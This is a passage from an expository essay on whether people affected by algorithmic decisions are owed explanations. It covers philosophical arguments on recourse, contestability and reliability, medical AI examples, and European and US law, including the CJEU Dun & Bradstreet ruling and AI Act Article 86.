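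Some philosophers accept that people are owed something but think Vredenburgh gives the wrong reason or an incomplete one. According to Huang and Grote, both Grant and colleagues and Dishaw, writing in 2025, hold that a right to explanation needs a more fundamental basis than informed self-advocacy. For example, if Ana were about to emigrate and would neither appeal nor apply again, an explanation would do nothing for her plans, yet it would still seem wrong for the lender to refuse to say why it turned her down. Dishaw defends a right to justification, which would require the reasons for the particular decision. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from trust and reject the idea that informed consent is a single, completed transaction, especially when a business later uses people's data for another purpose.

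### What the public can ask

A rule can matter to people who never receive a decision under it. These people also have the interest in having a say that Vredenburgh describes. American agencies that want to change a rule must usually publish a notice explaining the need for the change, their authority to make it and their reasons, and then invite comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all data equally. If it had asked only whether providers should do so, many people wouldn't have understood the question or known what to consider in answering it.

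Seth Lazar bases the public's claim on political legitimacy. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, he argues that governing power must meet a publicity requirement: people in general must be able to know how it is used and challenge it if necessary. Taylor says this is owed to those who authorise the power, who must be able to tell whether it is being used legitimately and with proper authority. Opaque systems may make this impossible. If a benefits office lets a network decide whose claims to investigate, and not even the office knows what the network responds to, citizens cannot tell whether the office is using its powers for the purpose they were granted.

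*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) adds a standard for the reasons a decision-maker gives. Binns calls a decision-maker accountable if it has to justify its conduct to affected people and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. Because people disagree about what is adequate, he turns to public reason, the idea that rules and institutions need a justification in common principles that doesn't depend on controversial claims citizens might reasonably reject. A benefits office could justify giving priority to parents on the grounds that children cost money, but not giving priority to married people on the grounds that marriage is the only virtuous way to live, even if its model identified married people accurately.

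But it doesn't follow that every output needs an explanation. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that medical AI could pass the review that public reason requires without being explainable in any strong sense. For some purposes, the public needs to know much less than how a model works in full. In the health care case, knowing that the algorithm predicted cost would have been enough to start an argument about whether it should, though no patient could have learned from that whether the hospital had her diagnoses right.

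### The next decision and the last one

Huang and Grote separate three purposes that people often conflate when they ask for explanations: justification, recourse and contestability. They use "justification" to mean defending the use of a model at all, for everyone it will affect. Developers and decision-makers have to show that the model is reliable and fair. Laypeople can't check this themselves, so they are entitled to assurance that competent experts have done so. (Dishaw disagrees; he thinks a justification must give the reasons for the individual decision.) Recourse and contestability both concern a single person's case.

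Recourse is the affected person's ability to get a better decision in future by changing something. A rejected job applicant might hear that one more internship would have got her an interview. Hearing that she would have got one if she were three years younger doesn't help, because she can't change her age. Changes that people can make may also affect other facts in their files. For example, Ana might have to borrow for the training course that raises her income, and the extra debt could get her refused again. Researchers have therefore suggested recommending actions that take side effects into account, instead of only listing inputs that would have led to a better decision.

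Contestability is the affected person's ability to get a past decision revoked by showing a fault in it. Someone seeking recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the decision-maker wants to help, while someone contesting a decision doubts both. The decision-maker may also have good reason to hide the fault. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that her credit history was insufficient and her debt too high for her income. This explanation gives her no way to check whether the decision was correct.

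### A missed payment that never happened

Suppose that Ana's missed payment is a clerk's mistake. Her correct score is 24, which is enough for approval. Whether she finds out depends on what the lender tells her:

| What Ana learns | What she can work out |
| --- | --- |
| An income of 33 would have been enough | Nothing about the error |
| A debt of 10 would have been enough | Nothing about the error |
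| She would have got the loan without the missed payment | The lender has recorded a payment as missed when it wasn't |
| The missed payment cost her 10 points | The same |
| The formula and the pass mark, but not her file | Her own details give 24, so something is wrong somewhere |

The statement about income is true, but it could harm her, because she might spend a year trying to earn another 3,000 that she never needed.

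Huang and Grote describe a similar case. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records give her too high a ratio of debt to income, perhaps through a clerical error, a wrong formula or old data. If the bank happens to tell her what ratio would have been low enough, she can calculate that hers already is. But such errors tend to be random, so no method of choosing counterfactuals can reliably pick the one that reveals them. Choosing only changes the applicant could make, to give her recourse, would make things worse for Ana. She can't go back and make the payment she supposedly missed, so the lender would leave out the one counterfactual that exposed its mistake.

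Huang and Grote think the bank would do better to ask Aisha whether its records are correct. This helps Karlan and Kugelberg's case a little, because showing people their data differs from explaining a decision. Ana would spot the mistake at once in a file with three entries, but if there were three hundred, she would want to know which ones had counted against her, and an explanation would help her use the file.

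### Discrimination and exceptions

Counterfactuals are better at revealing some kinds of discrimination. Sam's bank told him only that his credit score was too low. If the bank had also had to tell him that he would have got the loan if he were White, he would have had strong grounds for demanding a review. Huang and Grote think an affected person should be able to rely on a counterfactual like this even if race was not the main reason for the decision and some smaller change would also have reversed it. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired either with one more year of experience or if he were White. An employer that can choose between these explanations will prefer to cite experience.

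Checking properly for discrimination can take a lot of counterfactuals. A woman who isn't white might find that neither being white nor being a man would have got her an interview, but that being a white man would. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of features as well as single ones. With ten forbidden features, each with one alternative, that makes 1,023 counterfactuals. Testing them all still doesn't help much if the model has no entry for race and relies on postcodes instead. Even if a better test result would have got Behm the job, he still had to show that his disorder had lowered the result and that the disorder didn't affect his work.

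Sometimes a model is accurate in general but wrong about someone unusual. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual explanation tells him that it would not have done so if he ate meat. This makes sense for most people, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern the model relied on, and he can object that it doesn't apply to him, but only because he knows about iron, anaemia and his own condition.

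Huang and Grote count evidence as sufficient if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would be enough to overturn the decision, and counterfactuals are much weaker evidence by that standard. Suppose Ana learns that the lender's network would have approved someone almost identical to her. Even if two such similar people ought to get the same answer, the mistake could be approving the other person. The different answers might also be legitimate, as when a lender refuses someone aged 17 and approves someone aged 18. This argument doesn't undermine Sam's complaint, because Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the decision-maker's norms and consider only whether it has judged the person correctly by them.

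They recommend other kinds of evidence, including proof that the file is wrong and relevant facts that the model never received, such as Yaojun's diagnosis. Another kind comes from retraining the model. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights, and all of them perform well. Sixty refuse Ana and 40 approve her. Whichever answer her details support, at least 40 of the networks are wrong, so a network chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the network it used, Ana has a serious objection that she can make without knowing anything about finance, though she needs the lender to train the other 99 networks and tell her the result.

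### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose that affected people should be able to query a model several times, with changes of their choosing. This reduces the decision-maker's power to select a convenient explanation. Sam could ask what would have happened if he were White. Ana should begin by entering her own details as she knows them, with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and no missed payments. If the system approves her, she knows that the lender's file on her must be wrong. This check works as well with a network as with the formula.

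But people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who can't think of any relevant change in his life until a doctor asks the right questions. Behm might not have thought to connect his disorder with a personality test. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a summary of the features that matter most to the model on average. Like Vredenburgh, they also want caseworkers to help.

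The number of queries also has to be limited, because someone with enough answers can reconstruct the model or infer private information. Four queries would be enough to reconstruct the lender's formula if each one returned a score. A query with zero for every input returns 0. Three more queries, each changing only income, debt or missed payments from zero to one, return the weights 2, −3 and −10. Reconstructing a network would take far more queries, but a limit strict enough to protect it might also stop someone like Sam from finding the combination he needs.

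People who know how a model works can also game it. Ana, with the missed payment still on her file, could borrow 2,000 from her sister for a week without telling the lender, pay down her recorded debt to 10 and score exactly 20. She would be no more likely to repay the loan. Huang and Grote worry that privileged people find gaming easier, so that openness could increase inequality. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) considers gaming, privacy and trade secrets, and concludes that for now only oversight bodies should have full access. An oversight body could have discovered the bank's different thresholds for Black and White applicants, but it would have no way of knowing that Ana had made every payment on time.

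Caseworkers are probably the most expensive part of the proposal. Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, ask whether language models could make explanations cheaper, and Vredenburgh already allows AI systems to serve as free experts in some lower-stakes decisions. Huang and Grote don't say how much cost would be too much. They reply to critics who prefer audits or safety testing that these alternatives leave affected people with nothing to do for themselves. But the cost depends heavily on the kind of error. Showing Ana the three entries in her file would cost almost nothing and would give her no new way to game the formula, whereas Sam needed an answer about race that his bank had strong reasons not to volunteer.

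## Whether proven reliability can replace explanation

Sam would have had a complaint against his bank even if its model had predicted repayment perfectly, because the bank based its decision on something it should have ignored. In many decisions, though, the affected person mostly wants the right answer. A patient with a dark mole wants to know whether it is cancer, and if a system has classified thousands of moles correctly, she may not care how it did so. Several philosophers conclude that testing can replace explanation, so people may use an opaque model once it has a good enough record.

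### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors gave patients aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century and are still unsure why it works. Babic and colleagues add paracetamol, which people trust although researchers are still working out how it works. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviews the debate about AI that helps doctors make decisions. It traces the comparison between such drugs and opaque AI to a 2019 essay by the philosopher Alex John London.

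Treatments based on convincing explanations have also harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at risk of lung cancer, but they stopped their trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, although their developers had some theory of why they should work. If such theories are so often wrong, a hospital that rejects a more accurate AI system because nobody can explain it may harm patients for little benefit.

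People who argue that proven reliability can replace explanation still want models tested before hospitals trust them. They would approve a model for a specific task, as regulators approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would have to test the model on data from several places and compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and someone would have to keep checking it afterwards.

Testing a model is harder than testing a drug in one respect, because a model's accuracy can depend on the local patients, equipment and records, while a tablet contains the same molecules everywhere. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

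A model can also be reliable for one purpose and dangerous for another. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive, so the network was right about who would die under the usual care. If a hospital had used it to decide who could safely go home, it would have sent away people who badly needed treatment. Defenders of testing reply correctly that the hospital should validate the model for that second use, but someone first has to notice that the use has changed. The accuracy figures would have looked excellent, but a doctor who learned that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk would probably have asked why.

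The analogy also assumes that the affected person is like a patient. Someone who takes an aspirin chooses to take it, hopes to benefit, and can usually tell whether the headache has gone. Ana did not choose her lender's model, and the lender did not refuse her a loan for her benefit.

### Justified belief from a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma rely on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Its users cannot follow the calculation, but they are justified in believing a dose is right because the system has usually been right.

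Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is reliable. Its developers can compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental results. They can test its robustness by checking whether a result reflects something real or only an accident of how they built the model. They can look at the record of similar systems, including failures, and they can ask experts to judge the results. None of this requires anyone to follow the steps by which the system arrived at a particular dose.

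Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't do better. Suppose a hospital explains dose-AI with a second program that displays the factors behind each dose. The staff then have to trust the second program, which they may understand no better than the first. This is a good argument against many post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a formula like the lender's, where the explanation is the calculation itself. Later in the paper, Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism can do without it.

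Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable system finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the system and put safety first. A system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive may also be right about survival but give poor advice to a patient who mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma blame this on the lack of choice rather than on opacity, and suggest that the system list several suitable treatments with their risks. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. The first is that someone can be justified in believing something without being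 justified in acting on it.

### The hundredth case

If a system is right in 99 of 100 cases, that figure describes the system as a whole and is the same for everyone it judges. The one person it gets wrong sees the same kind of output as the other 99, so they cannot tell from the output or the system's record that their decision is wrong.

Her position may be worse than the figure suggests. Suppose a benefits office uses such a system on 10,000 claimants, 100 of whom are committing fraud. The system correctly classifies 99% of the fraudulent claimants and 99% of the honest ones.

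| | Flagged as fraud | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The system is right about 9,900 of the 10,000 people, so the office can truthfully call it 99% accurate, but half of the 198 people it flags are honest. The rarer fraud is, the larger that share becomes, because there are more honest people to flag wrongly.

Whether an explanation would help one of those 99 honest people depends on what went wrong:

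- **The file contains a false fact.** An explanation that names this fact will expose the error, as it would for Ana if her missed payment never happened.
- **The facts are true but she is an exception.** Like Yaojun, she may be able to say why the usual pattern doesn't fit her, for instance that she moved house four times in a year to escape a violent partner.
- **The facts are true and she has nothing to add.** She is honest but looks exactly like people who usually aren't. A perfect explanation would tell her only that, and the office would have to investigate to find out that she is innocent.

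Ana could be in this last position if her missed payment were real. Even if nine out of ten people who score 14 default, she may be the tenth, and she could read the whole formula without finding a mistake. An explanation may also fail in the first two cases if it is unfaithful and names the wrong fact.

The hundredth case also makes it doubtful that someone who relies on an unexplained output *knows* it is correct, even when it is. Many philosophers think that knowledge excludes luck. If you hold one of a thousand lottery tickets, you have excellent grounds for believing that you will lose, but most people hesitate to say that you know it before the draw. A doctor who believes a correct diagnosis because the system is 99% reliable is in a similar position, since she would have seen the same screen and been just as confident if this had been the hundredth patient.

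This argument could rule out too much, since a nurse can surely know a patient's temperature from a thermometer she couldn't explain. But a broken thermometer is often easy to notice, because it gives an implausible reading such as 20 degrees, or one that doesn't match the patient's hot forehead. A wrong prediction that a cancer will return looks just like a right one, and the doctor may have no other way to check it before choosing a treatment. The comparison suggests that the doctor needs a way to notice errors, which could be an explanation or another test.

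### Supervising a system that is usually right

Organisations often put a person in charge to guard against a reliable system's rare errors. Durán and Jongsma want doctors to review a system's recommendations instead of following them blindly. They think doctors can be responsible for using an opaque system, just as doctors are responsible for using MRI scanners they can't fully explain.

A scanner, however, produces a picture that the doctor interprets herself. Herbert, the personnel manager in Baum and colleagues' example, receives the finished conclusion that April is not among the best candidates. He can't answer for that conclusion if he can't assess it. The system's good record is evidence that it is usually right, but he needs to know whether it is right about April.

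A system's track record does little to help a supervisor correct its mistakes. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases about whether a patient has a certain condition, the system is right in 95, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the system will be right in 19 of every 100 cases (0.95 × 0.20), and only the doctor in 4 (0.05 × 0.80). If she knows only the two records, she should defer to the system every time they disagree, because it is right in 19 of those 23 cases. But then she never corrects it, and the hospital would reach the same diagnoses without her. To be useful as a supervisor, she needs a way to recognise the 4 cases in which she is right and the system is wrong.

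An explanation might show, for example, that the system's output depended on a ruler that happened to be in the photograph. Experiments can test whether doctors are able to use explanations in this way.

According to Freyer and colleagues, Kempt and Nagel suggest dealing with such disagreements by asking a second doctor. This may not be enough if the second doctor adds only another opinion. If she is also right in 80 of 100 cases and her mistakes are unrelated to the first doctor's and the system's, the two doctors will agree against the system in 70 of 1,000 cases, and the system will be right in 38 of those. A second opinion helps more if the doctors discuss the patient and one of them has noticed something the system couldn't take into account. In a later paper, Kempt and colleagues say that doctors must consider a beneficial system's advice but may responsibly disagree if they give reasons.

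Theunissen and Browning, also among the papers in the review, argue that the institution that introduced the system must provide grounds for relying on it. This reasonably answers who should be liable when a system makes too many mistakes, but it means admitting that the doctor on duty is not really supervising individual decisions.

### Whether people are just as opaque

If the hospital got rid of the system, its patients would depend on the doctor's judgement, which may also be hard to explain. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may be influenced by an applicant's clothes without realising it. Judges have wide discretion, and appeal courts rarely overturn their view of whether a witness was telling the truth. People can also be satisfied with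 very poor reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people who wanted to jump the queue for a photocopier had more success if they added that they had to make copies, which didn't explain why they should go first.

People can give sincere reasons for choices they never made. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Young (2022) reports Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues' view that people object more to algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

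Zerilli and colleagues want machines to explain decisions as people do, such as by identifying the factors that counted most. They don't oppose a right to explanation, but they think a full description of the mechanism is usually unhelpful. A driver might instead hear that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had driven less at night. For both human and machine decisions, they think the standard of explanation should depend on how much is at stake.

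Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the double standard argument to two premises, both open to dispute. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is true, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

The second premise does not account for our ability to redesign machines. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor gave the flight software a false reading of the plane's angle and the software pushed the nose down. The kind of explanation we accept from people would stop there, because lowering the nose was reasonable if the reading was correct. To change the software, engineers also needed to know that it relied heavily on a single sensor. We cannot redesign a pilot's brain this way. If we can make a machine more transparent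 than a person at a reasonable cost, people's opacity is a poor reason not to do it.

The first premise is also doubtful, because some networks may contain nothing that corresponds to a human reason. A network that recognises dogs may depend on a combination of pixels that people have no word for. A program can translate that combination into "ears and a tail", but readers can't check the translation against the original.

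Another reply to the first premise is that people who give a reason tend to act on it from then on, partly because others criticise them if they don't. In follow-ups to the experiment with the photographs, participants who chose again tended to pick the face they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. In a similar experiment on political opinions, participants whose answers had been secretly reversed still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had argued for it. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire someone with even less the next day. Her reason works partly as a promise, even if it wasn't what moved her. A program that writes a post hoc explanation doesn't bind the model in this way.

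This makes human reasons more useful for predicting later decisions, but it doesn't make them more accurate explanations of past ones, so the rejected applicant still may not know why the recruiter rejected her. An organisation can also make promises on a machine's behalf. If Ana's lender told her it refused her because of her debt, it could promise to review any later decision that didn't fit that reason. Customers could then hold the lender to that promise.

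### Robbins's dilemma

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) thinks the need for explanation depends on whether anyone can check the output. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can check this with a biopsy. Once she has the result, the patient's treatment doesn't depend on whether the system responded to the shape of the mole's edge. A win can likewise show that a Go program's surprising move was good.

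The biopsy, however, can correct only false alarms, because doctors remove the moles that the system classifies as dangerous. If it classifies a cancer as harmless, they may send the patient home without the biopsy that would have revealed the mistake. Robbins's example therefore works best for false alarms, which are usually the less dangerous error.

Nobody can check in this way whether someone is the best candidate for a job. Even if the person hired does well, somebody else might have done better. A hiring committee would defend its choice by defending its criteria, so an explanation seems most necessary here. But Robbins doubts that post hoc explanations can provide one. He compares them to asking an outside committee to guess how the real one decided, from the applications and the name of the person hired, without speaking to the real committee's members.

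His objection leads to a dilemma he has pressed since 2019. To approve or reject a decision based on an explanation, someone has to know which considerations are acceptable. If we already know them, we can write them down as rules and don't need machine learning. If we don't, we can't tell whether an unfamiliar consideration in the explanation is a discovery or a mistake. Machine learning is attractive because it finds patterns that people can't state.

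One answer is that we may know the right factors without knowing how much each should count. A lender may be confident that income, debt and missed payments are relevant but not know whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 10 points or 4. Data from ten thousand past loans can help estimate these weights. The lender can then reject any that seem wrong, such as one that raises the score for missed payments. We may also know that certain factors are unacceptable without having a complete list of the acceptable ones. For example, we can reject red sports cars as a factor in organ allocation without a full theory of how organs should be allocated.

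Robbins replies that a model may use a proxy for race made up of so many details that nobody recognises it in an explanation. This objection is strong when a model draws on hundreds of facts and weaker when it uses three.

The dilemma is hardest to escape with photographs and recordings, where people can't even list the relevant factors. Someone can often check the output in these cases, as with the mole. With a system that scores job applicants from videos of their interviews, however, nobody can say which features of a face or voice should count or check whether the highest scorer was the best candidate. Robbins concludes that people should avoid opaque models altogether where they need to be able to interpret the model. His objection to explainable AI therefore supports the demand for interpretable models.

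### Where reliability is enough

The medical ethics literature is divided on whether medical AI must be explainable. Freyer and colleagues found 44 papers, published between 2016 and 2024, that took a position and gave reasons. Seventeen required explainability and 27 rejected it as a general requirement, although in 10 of those 27 the answer depended on the circumstances.

Both sides often start from the same facts. Some opponents of requiring explanations say that post hoc explanations create false confidence, so hospitals should rely on testing. Three of the papers supporting the requirement agree that these explanations are flawed, but conclude that hospitals should use only interpretable models. Both sides also appeal to informed consent. Supporters argue that patients can't take part in a decision without understanding the recommendation, while opponents argue that patients need to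 know only its risks and benefits, as with any treatment.

The count also exaggerates the disagreement between the two sides. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI allocates scarce medical resources. Freyer and colleagues count it among the 27 opponents, grouping it with papers that say the need for explainability depends on context.

The case for relying on testing is strongest when a decision resembles the diagnosis of a mole. The diagnosis is either right or wrong, someone can soon check both positive and negative results, and the system has handled many similar cases under similar conditions. The patient wants the same thing as the doctor and can refuse the treatment. If an opaque system is clearly more accurate here, insisting on an explanation could do the patient more harm than good.

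Proven reliability is harder to substitute for explanation in hiring, lending and organ allocation. Decision-makers often never learn how the people they turned down would have fared, so their record is incomplete. Some grounds for a decision are forbidden even if they predict well. The people affected have usually not agreed to the method, and they may know something about their own cases that would change the result if they knew what to dispute.

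The same output can require an explanation for one use but not for another. Babic and colleagues mention a neural network from Stanford that used health records to predict which patients would die within 3 to 12 months, so that they could receive palliative care. A hospital can check those predictions against later deaths. If it uses them only to decide whom to approach about palliative care, a record of accurate predictions may be enough, although it still has to consider whether a patient wants to hear such a prediction. If it used them to decide who gets the last bed in intensive care, a patient it turned away could reasonably ask what had counted against her.

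The available alternatives also matter. Freyer and colleagues describe an argument by Kempt and colleagues that regions with few medical specialists might justifiably accept less explainable systems until they have more specialists. Without such a system, a patient there may get no diagnosis at all, whereas a patient in a city with several specialists can ask for a reason and still receive treatment.

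## What the law requires an explanation to contain

A hospital or lender can usually keep its reasons for a decision private unless a law requires it to disclose them, even if it has a moral duty to explain. Several laws do require disclosure, but they differ in which decisions they cover and what they require. The fullest account of what an explanation must contain comes from a European case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

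### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

CK relied on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court, claiming that the rest was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian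 court ruled that what the company had told her was not enough for her to understand the score.

That ruling became final. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing new since then. CK then asked another Austrian court to enforce the ruling.

That court found clear signs that what the company had told CK was also untrue. The information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment that lost her the contract was that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. If equal weighting produced the good rating, it did not explain why she was refused the contract.

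A court-appointed expert listed the minimum that CK should receive: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value of each factor in her case, and the ranges within which different data got the same value (for instance, whether every age from 30 to 39 counts the same). The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's explanation. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

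### Procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision because its calculations are complicated. Under the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, adds that they must be able to understand how the company used that data.

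The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Ana's lender could do this by giving her the three rows that show what would have got her the loan. The Court dealt separately with mistakes in the data. Article 15 also entitles people to see the data a company holds about them, so if Ana's missed payment were a clerk's mistake, she could ask for her file and find the false entry.

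The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, so one that only sounded right would not be enough. The Court said Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the assessment behind the refusal, including why that assessment differed from the result it had given CK. This standard is hard to meet for a lender with an opaque network, because a post hoc explanation helps only if it accurately describes what the network did. The Court did not say how much a concise explanation may leave out and still be faithful.

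### Checking an explanation that contains secrets

CK had good reason to doubt the company's account, but the list of scores that would have let her check it contained other people's data. The formula might also have been a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company which thinks an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

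Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the interests to be weighed in each case. CK may never see the other scores, but a judge could use them to find out whether the company had told her the truth. This gives her some protection against an unfaithful explanation if she goes to court or complains to the regulator.

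The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so CK did not learn from the judgment why she had been turned down. The ruling did affect other companies, and in March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about it.

### Three European rights compared

The right that CK used applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions and, where it allows them, generally lets people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The Court of Justice treated the explanation as a way to help people use these rights, since they can't contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

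On a literal reading, a company could avoid the GDPR right by having an employee approve each output. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how the Court narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score from an outside agency, the score itself can count as an automated decision. It is less clear whether the right applies when someone like Herbert, the personnel manager, considers a system's advice and reaches his own view.

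Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers Herbert's case better. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the decision. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. April could ask Herbert's company to explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". But the article does not mention the system's logic. The company might tell April that Herbert relied on a ranking that left her out and that he valued experience most, but not why the system ranked her low.

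The third right is in Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive. It applies whenever automated processing of personal data is used in assessing whether a consumer can repay a loan, so Ana wouldn't need to show that the decision was fully automated. She could ask for an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
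| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may ask | The person whose data the system used | An affected person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | A consumer whose creditworthiness the lender assesses |
| Which decisions | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that rest on a high-risk system's output | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
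| What they must learn | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to consumer credit scoring, because the directive already provides the right there. AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. The European consumer federation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, is more hopeful. It argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively.

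### What applies in December 2026

The GDPR has applied since 2018. The Consumer Credit Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, so Ana's new right would be only a few weeks old.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending will now apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86 or include it among the postponed provisions. The rest of the Act became generally applicable in August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation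 Timeline*.

But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. If April asked for an explanation today, she could argue that her right is in force because the Act already lists hiring systems in an annex. The company could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The Omnibus does not resolve this dispute.

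April might have to wait even longer if the company's system is already on the market. The Act will apply to operators of existing high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the postponed rules take effect. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change, but private companies have no such deadline. Without such a change, Herbert's employer could argue that it never owes April an explanation under Article 86.

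The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22C to it. Under this article, an organisation that makes a significant, fully automated decision about a person must give them information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22C does not specify what the information must contain, and the ruling in CK's case does not bind British courts.

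### Specific reasons in American credit law

American credit law is older and narrower, but more precise about what an explanation must contain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to include the principal ones. Ana's lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the pass mark or did not meet its internal standards.

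The official commentary on Regulation B also describes how a lender can find the principal reasons when it uses a scoring system. It may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who reached the pass mark or scored slightly above it. Or it may compare them with the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. With invented averages, Ana's case might look like this:

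| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 60 | −36 | −10 | 14 |
| Average of those who just passed | 58 | −30 | −8 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 64 | −42 | −4 | 18 |

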